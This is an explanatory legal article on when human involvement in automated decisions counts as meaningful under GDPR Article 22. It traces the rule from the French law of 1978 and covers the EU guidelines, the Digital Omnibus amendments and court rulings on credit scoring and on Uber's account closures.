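# Meaningful human intervention in automated decisions: EU and Council of Europe rules and guidance

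## What human intervention means in law and where the idea comes from

In European data protection law, human intervention is the part a person plays in a decision that a computer makes or helps to make about somebody. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Where it permits them, it usually gives the person affected a right to have a human look at the case. A parallel EU directive covers the police and criminal justice authorities, and separate European treaties extend to countries outside the EU. The recurring difficulty is deciding how much the human has to do for their part to count as human intervention.

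Suppose a bank scores loan applications with software, and an applicant's score falls below the cut-off. A clerk opens the file, and the bank sends a refusal under the clerk's name. The applicant gets the same letter however the clerk reached the decision. The clerk may have read the payslips, seen that the score rested partly on a debt the applicant had since repaid, and refused anyway because the income was too low. Or the clerk may confirm two hundred files a day, have no authority to depart from a score, and never have done so.

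The applicant's legal position, though, depends on what the clerk did. If the clerk really weighed the file, a human made the decision, and the special rules in Article 22 of the GDPR do not apply (the ordinary rules on personal data still do). If the clerk only passed the score along, the decision was "solely automated", which in law means that no human took a meaningful part in it. The bank then needs one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consented. The bank also has to tell the applicant about the automated decision and explain the logic behind it. A bank can avoid these requirements if it can show that a clerk made the decision, so it has a motive to overstate the clerk's role.

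### Threshold and remedy

Human intervention has two functions in Article 22. It acts as a threshold when it comes before a decision takes effect, because it keeps the decision outside the rules on solely automated ones. It acts as a remedy when someone who has received a solely automated decision asks for a human to review it. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) calls the threshold a "human in the loop" and the remedy a "human on request", using two examples from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. In the first, only a human may refuse an application for social security benefits. In the second, a system refuses a credit card application at once, and a human must be available to review the refusal later.

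Who benefits matters more than the timing. A working threshold protects every applicant, even those who do not know that software scored them, while the remedy helps only people who ask for it. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that this favours people with the time and resources to complain. Relying on requests also skews which errors come to light, because applicants the system wrongly refused may object, but those it wrongly approved will not. However, the remedy lets the reviewer hear from the applicant, which the threshold does not. Article 22(3) pairs the right to human intervention with rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision, and Lazcoz and de Hert treat contesting as the real aim and the human reviewer as a means to it.

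A failure of the threshold can trigger the duty to provide the remedy. To see how, go back to the clerk who confirms everything, and suppose a court looks into the matter:

- The bank argues that the clerk decided. The court finds that the clerk had no real influence, so the decision was solely automated from the start.
- The court then asks whether one of the three grounds applied. If none did, the refusal was unlawful, and offering a review now does not cure that.
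- If the bank can rely on contract or consent, it owed the applicant at least human intervention, a hearing of their view and a way to contest the result. It probably offered none of these, because it thought Article 22 did not apply.
- If the bank relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the applicant. Here Article 22 does not specify human intervention, although the equivalent rule for police and criminal justice does.

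Lazcoz and de Hert read the EU guidelines as requiring meaningful intervention in both roles, so on their reading it would not help the bank to send the complaint back to the same clerk for another click.

The weak point in this scheme is that breaches are hard to detect. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that people have no individual right to learn about the human in the loop who supposedly kept their decision outside Article 22. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation can therefore interpret the rule narrowly, classify its process as human decision-making, and tell the applicant nothing, which makes a breach practically impossible to discover. The applicant in the bank example would have no reason to complain about the clerk's part unless they suspected it was a formality.

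### Decision support, profiling and automation bias

A decision-support system gives a score or recommendation to a human who formally decides. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined applications more or less closely according to the level. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but then promised, before a court could hear the case, to stop using it (Palmiotto 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). The reply may well have been accurate, but a tool can heavily influence an outcome without making the decision.

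Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A lender profiles an applicant when it infers from the behaviour of similar customers that the applicant is likely to miss payments. Counting customers by age for a statistical overview is not profiling, because nobody draws a conclusion about an individual. Profiling can contribute to decision support or to a solely automated decision, or it can lead to no decision at all.

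Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A clerk shows it when they see "high risk" on the screen and then skim past the payslips that contradict it. The clerk may have full authority to disagree and may sincerely believe that they decided for themselves. Experiments measuring how often this happens have had mixed results, but the possibility alone makes it hard to infer that a human really made the decision just because one was present.

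### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The rule has its roots in the French data protection law of January 1978. Under Article 2, in the final text of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour may not be based on any automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, such processing may not be the *sole* basis. A bank could therefore use a personality profile in refusing a customer, as long as it also relied on something else. A judge could not base a decision on one at all, even after careful human review. Article 3 added a related early remedy by giving people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are invoked against them.

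French legislators have kept this distinction. In April 2018, Forteza (2018), rapporteur on a new data protection bill, restated both halves in updated wording in *Amendement n° CL104*, which passed. The EU adopted only the half containing the word "sole". That choice matters in criminal justice, where the 1978 law did not treat human involvement as a way to make a personality profile acceptable.

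Few other countries had such a rule when the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) put forward the first draft of a Europe-wide directive. Article 15 of the resulting 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

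Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found this provision innovative and hard to interpret. A member state could implement it as a right to object, so that automated decisions continued unless someone complained. In Bygrave's reading, even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them. If "solely" were read very strictly, the provision would cover no decisions, because humans write the programs. Bygrave therefore proposed a relative test based on whether any person exercised real influence on the outcome. A decision formally made by a person could still count as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result first.

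Some scholars read the word differently. Relying on German case law under the Directive, they thought that even nominal human involvement would keep a decision outside the rule. The question seldom had to be decided because, as Lazcoz and de Hert report, authorities rarely enforced Article 15 and organisations easily got around it.

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not they involve profiling, and explicitly includes the right to human intervention. EU regulators also read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the text still uses the word "right".

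The wording of Article 22 may change again, because the European Commission has proposed recasting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that circulated among the member states early in 2026 appeared to drop that change. The member states announced their agreed position on the package on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

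### Why require a human at all

The drafters and their commentators gave several reasons, and they do not all call for the same kind of human.

In 1990 the Commission wanted people to have a chance to be heard. Bygrave quotes its worry that powerful institutions would make decisions about people based on their "data shadow" and leave them no way to influence the result. Two years later the Commission added a concern that human decision-makers may abdicate responsibility by giving too much weight to a computer's output, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Bygrave adds that simply being judged by a machine may insult a person's dignity, at least where the person had no reason to expect it. The most practical reason for human intervention is to guard against error. Palmiotto points to Recital 71 in the preamble of the GDPR, which mentions inaccurate data and discriminatory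 effects.

These concerns have different implications in the bank example. A conscientious clerk who studies the file but never contacts the applicant satisfies the concern about responsibility but doesn't give the applicant a chance to be heard. Even a perfectly accurate scoring system would be objectionable if the purpose of intervention is to protect dignity. If the purpose is to reduce errors, its value depends on whether clerks catch mistakes, and they may add their own. Levitina notes that reviewers can trust a system too little as well as too much, and can introduce biases that the system did not have.

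The 1992 concern also fits awkwardly with the rule it was meant to justify. The Commission was describing a problem of decision support, in which a human decision-maker leans too heavily on a computer, but the rule covers only solely automated decisions. The concern fits the rule only if a decision counts as solely automated when the human defers completely, which is a good argument for Bygrave's reading of "solely". Even then, the rule may not cover decisions by a clerk who defers most of the time, but not always. Such decisions can cause severe harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Palmiotto notes, the risk-scoring system did not itself take the decisions, and thousands of families still fell into debt.

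Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that responsibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. They argue that an organisation should have to show that its reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate decisions, whether or not anyone complains. This seems right for the threshold, because the applicant can see little of it. But this duty does not replace the remedy, because internal checks do not give the applicant a say.

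### Who makes the rules

The rules and guidance come from two organisations, the European Union and the Council of Europe, which use confusingly similar terms. The EU has 27 member states. Its Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, adopt them. An EU regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, makes the final decision on what EU law means.

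The Council of Europe is a different organisation, with 46 member states, including all the EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. It works mainly through treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. People who believe a state has violated it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe also has its own data protection treaty, whose modernised version, Convention 108+, contains a right concerning automated decisions. The two organisations are separate enough that the Commission's 1990 package included a recommendation to open negotiations on joining the original version of that treaty.

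A national court may have to apply both systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the human rights convention. The judges expressly left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. They could avoid the argument over "solely" because, under Article 8, they had to assess how seriously a risk report affected someone's private life.

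Data protection authorities, independent public bodies in each country, handle day-to-day enforcement. The French law of 1978 created an early one, the CNIL, with 17 members and powers to inspect organisations on site, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors. Under the GDPR, these authorities can also impose large fines. In June 2021, the Italian authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders. Foodinho relied on the contract ground for its automated decisions, and Lazcoz and de Hert report that one of its violations was failing to put the Article 22(3) safeguards in place.

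### Binding law and soft law

Statutes, EU regulations and ratified treaties are binding, and courts can enforce them. Soft law, such as guidelines, charters and recommendations, guides conduct but is not binding. Recitals are in between. Judges use them to interpret a law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Scholars have argued so much about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision because the clearest statement of that right is in Recital 71, and Article 22 does not mention it.

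Soft law can still influence how courts interpret legislation. The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection with no power to legislate, issued its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in 2018. The Amsterdam District Court later adopted their central idea in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, holding that a decision is solely automated when it involves no *meaningful* human intervention. Article 22 does not contain the word "meaningful", and Lazcoz and de Hert would like legislators to add it to both the prohibition and the right to a reviewer.

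## The 2018 EU guidelines on automated decisions

The Amsterdam court took the word "meaningful" from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party published as a draft in October 2017 and revised in February 2018 (WP251rev.01). The final version's test for whether a human really took part in a decision is about half a page long, and readers need to know how Article 22 is structured to understand it.

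### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Working Party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying child or housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. Decisions about credit, health services, jobs or university places could be similarly significant. Most targeted advertising would not be, but the Working Party thought that regularly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might be. The bank's refusal in the earlier example clearly qualifies, because Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

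Paragraph 2 contains the three exceptions: contract, law and explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" for a contract strictly, so an organisation cannot use this exception if it could reach the same goal effectively with less intrusion on privacy. Its example of necessity is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically identify suitable candidates without software. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples of what a law might authorise.

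Paragraph 2 omits "legitimate interests", a flexible ground that companies use for much of their other processing of personal data. Companies use this ground after weighing their own interests against those of the people whose data they process.

Paragraph 3 applies the three safeguards (human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision) only to decisions based on contract or consent, not to those authorised by law. The Working Party blurred this distinction by mentioning the safeguards for both kinds of decision together and then writing that "such measures" should include human intervention as a minimum. This most naturally means that a law authorising automated decisions should also provide for a human reviewer. That may be good policy, but it goes further than the article, and guidelines cannot bind a legislature.

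Under paragraph 4, decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Either way, the organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place. Under recital 71, these decisions should not concern a child, but because the article does not repeat this, the Working Party declined to treat it as an absolute ban. It advised that, as a rule, organisations should not rely on the exceptions to make such decisions about children.

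### The test for human involvement

The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It said a decision is still solely automated if, for example, someone "routinely applies automatically generated profiles to individuals" and has no "actual influence on the result".

To count, human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The bank's clerk could lack authority because the bank forbids clerks to depart from the score, or lack competence because the clerk doesn't know what the score measures. A clerk with both might still look only at the score and not at the payslips.

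The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The duty to carry out an assessment is broader than Article 22. It covers systematic and extensive evaluations of people on which an organisation bases significant decisions, and the Working Party pointed out that the word "solely" does not appear there. A bank may therefore have to carry out an assessment even if its clerks really make the decisions. The record partly addresses the detection problem, because a data protection authority can compare it with what the clerks do. However, it describes the process the bank has designed, so it is not evidence that anyone read a particular file. The GDPR also does not oblige the bank to show it to the applicant.

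The Working Party said that an organisation with none of the three grounds could either abandon the plan or keep the profiling and "significantly" increase the level of human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated. The guidelines don't specify how much more intervention is enough.

The Working Party's wording on human intervention as a remedy is similar but slightly stricter. Someone with the authority and capability to change the decision "must" carry out the review, whereas the guidelines use "should" for the threshold. The reviewer should make a "thorough assessment" of all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. In the bank example, the reviewer would have to deal with the applicant's evidence that they had repaid the debt. The organisation must also provide a simple way to ask for a review. An annex of good practice suggests including a link to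 an appeals process in the decision itself, with agreed timescales and a named contact.

Neither version of the test requires the reviewer to be independent of the original decision. The clerk who approved the refusal without checking it properly could also conduct the review, as long as they had the authority to reverse the refusal and examined the file carefully this time. This seems to be a gap, since people are not usually the best judges of their own oversights.

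### Reviewers who agree with the machine

"Routinely" could refer to each file or to the process as a whole. Suppose the clerk confirms 190 files without reading them and studies the other ten. If real attention to some files makes the whole process count as human, the bank avoids Article 22 for the 190 unread files too. But Article 22 concerns "a decision" about a particular person, which is a good reason to assess each file separately. The Working Party also gave the routine clerk only as an example, so it probably did not mean to let organisations skip the review whenever they don't do so routinely.

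"Actual influence" is harder to interpret, but the Working Party must have meant that a reviewer can have it without changing the system's output. In its own example of a decision that falls outside Article 22, a human "reviews and takes account of other factors in making the final decision", and nothing in the example requires the human to disagree. If influence required a change, a clerk who thought carefully and agreed would have had none, and almost all decisions made with a highly accurate system would count as solely automated, however hard the clerks worked.

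If influence instead means only the reviewer's power to change the output, a clerk who has full authority but never thinks about using it would count as having influence. The rule against fabricated involvement would then achieve very little.

The most sensible reading is in between. The clerk has actual influence if their assessment would have changed the decision had the file given them reason to change it. A clerk who agrees with the system after real thought therefore meets the test. The result of a single case shows almost nothing about what the clerk would have done with a different file. A very low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change) does not settle the matter either, since it could come from deferential clerks or from an accurate system. Working conditions are better evidence. A clerk who confirms two hundred files in an eight-hour day has less than two and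 a half minutes for each, which is not long to check a credit history against a set of payslips.

### Objections to the 2017 draft

Privacy International, a London-based campaigning organisation, supported the rule against fabricated involvement but wanted a fuller explanation of what counts. Its *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2017) pointed to automation bias and gave the example of American judges who see a risk score before sentencing. The judge formally decides, but the score can be decisive. Privacy International argued that reviewers should be able to determine whether a profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination. They would need some technical understanding, and the system would have to be explainable and open to audit.

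Privacy International also thought that considering "all available input and output data" was not always feasible with machine learning, and that doing so would not prove meaningful involvement anyway. This objection is strong, because a clerk could scroll through every field that a credit model used and still not know why the applicant scored badly. Privacy International then asked whether all decisions by a model that nobody can interpret fall under Article 22, since no human can be meaningfully involved in them. The final guidelines do not answer this. They call for consideration of "all the relevant data" and for "competence", without defining either.

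Industry pushed in the other direction. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a law firm's think tank partly funded by 56 member companies, argued that human intervention depends on context and can happen at any time in the process. It said this could mean reviewing how the algorithm works or checking its inputs and outputs, and that any of these should take the decision outside Article 22.

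That would leave the rule with little effect. Most serious lenders test their scoring models, so on this view a lender could argue that an engineer's audit in January makes every refusal in June a human decision. The Centre added that human intervention must relate to a specific case in which someone invokes their right, but this suits a remedy much better than a test of whether the rule applies. The Working Party seems to have moved away from the Centre's position. Privacy International quotes the draft, which described an automated loan decision as one made "without any meaningful human input". The final version describes it as one made without a "prior and meaningful assessment by a human", so a check that comes only after the decision has reached the applicant does not count.

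The industry side had more success on the question of which effects are serious enough. After the Centre complained, the Working Party dropped the draft's phrase "more than trivial", which the Centre considered too low a bar, and the example of a phone company cutting off a customer who forgot to pay a bill before going on holiday.

### Prohibition or right

The biggest dispute over the draft was whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. A prohibition would mean that an organisation needs one of the three grounds before it automates a significant decision. If people have to invoke a right, the organisation can go ahead on any ordinary ground, including its legitimate interests, until somebody objects.

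The Centre for Information Policy Leadership gave the example of screening customers for money laundering where a financial regulator expects it but no law authorises it. Asking a suspected launderer for consent would defeat the purpose. Under a prohibition, the screening may well be unlawful. Meyer's news report from the time, *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, quoted the privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran, who thought a prohibition would effectively outlaw automated differential pricing.

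Those who saw Article 22 as a right rather than a prohibition had the plainer reading of the text. The article uses the word "right" and sits in the chapter on individuals' rights. The drafters wrote prohibitions explicitly elsewhere, as in Article 9, under which processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited". The Centre also relied on Article 12(2), which requires organisations to facilitate the exercise of rights under Articles 15 to 22. It asked how an organisation could facilitate a right not to be subject to something the organisation was already forbidden to do.

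In an annex to the final guidelines, the Working Party answered that the chapter on rights also contains duties that apply without any request, such as the duty to inform people about the use of their data. Article 12(2) still makes sense if Article 22(1) is a prohibition, because people can exercise the right to a human reviewer under Article 22(3). The Working Party's main argument concerned the exceptions. One is explicit consent, and a person cannot consent and object to the same processing. Anyone who objects is also in effect asking for a human reviewer. If Article 22(1) already gave them one on request, the contract and consent exceptions would have no purpose, since they too apply only if a human reviewer is available on request.

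This last argument is not decisive, because the exceptions also have a purpose on the Centre's reading. Where an exception applies, a person can't refuse an automated decision in advance and can only have it reviewed afterwards. Both readings are therefore coherent, and the text alone doesn't establish which is correct.

The better argument for a prohibition is the practical one that people often do not know they are being profiled, as Privacy International noted, so a right that depends on an objection would protect few of them. The Centre replied that organisations would still have to tell people about automated decisions. But an organisation that wrongly believes its clerks make the decisions will not tell them. The Working Party kept its position and stated it more firmly, changing the draft's statement that Article 22(1) "acts as a prohibition" to say that it "establishes a general prohibition".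 In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle.

### The proposed rewording

The European Commission reopened the question with its Digital Omnibus package, which it published on 19 November 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The proposal would remove the word "right" from paragraph 1. Under the proposed wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three grounds applies.

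EDRi objected that this moves away from a prohibition. Industry had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from similar wording in the Commission's original proposal for the GDPR, which said that a person "may be subjected" to an automated measure "only if" certain grounds applied. In 2017 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership argued that this wording leaned towards a prohibition, and that the legislators must have wanted a right instead because they removed the wording. "Forbidden unless" and "allowed only where" permit the same decisions, but the new form might still influence a judge in a doubtful case, since it presents automation as something the law allows.

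The Commission's proposed change to the contract exception would probably matter more. It would allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The accompanying recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one. This test compares automated solutions only with each other, not with having a person read the file. The employer in the Working Party's example needed software because it had tens of thousands of applications. Under the proposal, a lender with ten applications a week might also be able to automate its refusals.

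This would also give the bank less reason to pretend that a clerk decided, because it could easily use the contract exception. More applicants would then learn that software had refused them and could ask for a review. But fewer would have anyone look at their file before the decision, so the quality of the review would become more important.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, responded in February 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (2026). In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clarification to make the changes to Article 22 "meaningful and legally sound". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they supported clarifying the exceptions. However, they wanted the wording to keep the prohibition in principle, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish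 Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to drop the change. By April, however, a milder rewording was back. In a note to national delegations, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency explained that several of them had asked for one. It said its text preserved both the "structure of the prohibition" and the article's "rights-based nature".

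The draft of 21 May in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restores the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, followed by "unless" and the three grounds, and keeps the three safeguards for contract and consent. The recital retains the Commission's main point on contracts, that a decision can be necessary even if software is not the only way to make it. The draft therefore rejects the Commission's new opening wording but accepts much of the change that would affect lenders. It also keeps the word "right", whose ambiguity started the dispute in 2017.

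The May text was a working draft. The member states agreed their position in October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Any line could change before the two sides agree. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording. The Council's May draft leaves corresponding changes to the Law Enforcement Directive until after adoption.

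The Commission's package also included a separate omnibus on the AI Act, and the data protection bodies issued a separate opinion on it in January 2026. That omnibus has been in force since July. It postponed deadlines in the AI Act but did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

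## Two court tests: credit scores and drivers' accounts

Courts have worked out much of the meaning of "solely automated" in disputes over credit scores and ride-hailing drivers' accounts. In the credit cases, one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. The Court of Justice looked at how much weight the score carried in that decision. In the main driver case, Uber's staff reviewed alerts from its fraud software, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at what the staff did. The two tests can lead to different results for the same refusal.

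### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. Her dispute led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time.

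OQ had asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

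Under SCHUFA's argument, the human is one step further from the automated system than in the earlier bank example. SCHUFA could say that the lender decided, and the lender could say that its clerk decided. If both were right, nobody would have made an automated decision, even though the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The Court of Justice split Article 22(1) into three conditions:

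- **There must be a decision.** The Court read this word broadly, because Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". Calculating a score can therefore be a decision.
- **It must be based solely on automated processing.** The Court dealt with this in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described it as automated.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** Here the Court turned to the banks. Since a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

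The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. No clerk takes part in calculating the score, so the bank's clerk is irrelevant to the second condition. The clerk's role matters only to the third condition, as part of the evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

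The Court's reasoning on the second condition is too quick, because profiling does not have to be *solely* automated. A person may also contribute to an evaluation. This made no difference to OQ, but an agency whose analysts adjust scores by hand could reasonably argue that the Court has not addressed its situation.

The Court's better argument was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal could count as a decision, OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic of the score, because that right depends on an automated decision and SCHUFA would not have made one. She might have the right against the lender, but the lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by splitting one process between them.

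This argument is convincing for explanations but less so for human intervention. Someone at the agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan.

The judgment also settled whether a law that authorises automated decisions must provide for a human reviewer, which the Working Party's guidelines had left unclear. The CJEU held that the "suitable measures" in such a law must include at least human intervention, a hearing and a way to challenge the decision. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German law on scoring met these requirements. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, partly because that law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

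### What "draws strongly" leaves to national courts

The Court gave no percentage or other measure of how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. It also took the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals as given. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the wording of the Wiesbaden court's question suggested the score was decisive. Courts in later cases have to establish for themselves whether it was, and the answer could differ from lender to lender.

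A high refusal rate alone does not show that the score determines the bank's decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused the same 95 because of their incomes. The score then makes no difference, although the bank refuses low scorers "in almost all cases". A court would learn more by comparing low scorers with applicants who have similar incomes and better scores, or by asking whether the bank has a fixed cut-off. Applicants rarely have access to this information.

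German courts have differed on how much a claimant must show. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred from the score's commercial use and from banks' letters that the score was a clearly determining criterion. According to PayTechLaw, the court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision. PayTechLaw adds that lower courts generally seem to take a broad view.

The higher regional court in Munich was stricter in July 2025. It held in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025) that a claimant cannot get an injunction against scoring without setting out a decision that rested decisively on the score. The two courts may agree on the law, since the Bamberg claimant had the banks' letters. But if courts demand much more than such letters, part of the gap returns, because the applicant again needs information that only the lender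 has. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 22 in 2026, so there is still no EU-wide answer.

### Explaining the score

The Court of Justice said more about explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that the agency failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The remaining dispute was about what the agency had to disclose. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna thought the customer should get at least the underlying data and the mathematical formula, among other things.

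The Court of Justice focused more on whether the customer could use the information. In its press release, it summarised the requirement as an explanation that enables the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A complex formula alone would not achieve this. The applicant in the bank example needs to know that the old debt lowered her score so that she can send proof that she repaid it. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

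German courts have since ordered fairly specific explanations. The Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and how heavily they were weighted. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had not properly explained an 85.96% score to a consumer whose loan application later failed, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

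### An energy contract refused within a minute

The Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA judgment in September 2025. A man had applied online for electricity from Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier that used scores from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier sent him a welcome message at 13:29 and a rejection at 13:30, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. That timing would make it hard to argue that a person had assessed the application.

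KSV1870 maintained that its scores did not significantly influence its customers' decisions. Its contracts also required customers to guarantee that they complied with data protection law and to compensate KSV1870 if they did not, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. The man later found that his score had been wrong, and KSV1870 improved it. A human reviewer might have caught the mistake. The privacy organisation noyb, which represented him, complained in *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that the agency and its customers each seemed to pass responsibility for an individual review to the other.

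The Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) upheld the complaint against the agency. It also reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and required them to explain their decisions, noyb (2025) reported. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the order only bars KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting this man's score for use in an automated decision without his consent. Other consumers would have to file their own complaints to get the same protection, unless the agency changed its practice voluntarily.

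In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000. Software had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit records, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when the customers asked. The company made the decisions itself, not through an outside agency, so the authority did not need the "draws strongly" test.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

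A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam. In the case most relevant to human intervention, Uber had permanently closed drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud.

Uber said that its software only issued alerts, and that a specialised risk team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and closed an account only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" based on Uber's explanation, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*. WageIndicator's *March 2021* gives the same reason for the ruling: two employees had made the final decision.

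The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. It found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The team worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber gave the drivers no chance to be heard. Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to an account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers.

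The two courts seem to have differed mainly over evidence. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, which sounds rather good: a specialist team, written protocols and a requirement that two people agree. The Court of Appeal wanted to know whether the procedure had any substance. That is the better approach, because two people can agree to confirm an alert without either of them investigating it. Uber could have strengthened its case with records of what the reviewers checked in these drivers' files, or examples of flagged drivers they had cleared.

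The lack of a conversation with the driver is a more debatable reason, because Article 22 mentions a hearing only as part of the remedy. A reviewer might be able to rule out fraud from trip records alone. But if the software flags a detour, the driver may be the only person who knows that the road was closed. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a reviewer in a fraud case really assessed the facts without asking the driver.

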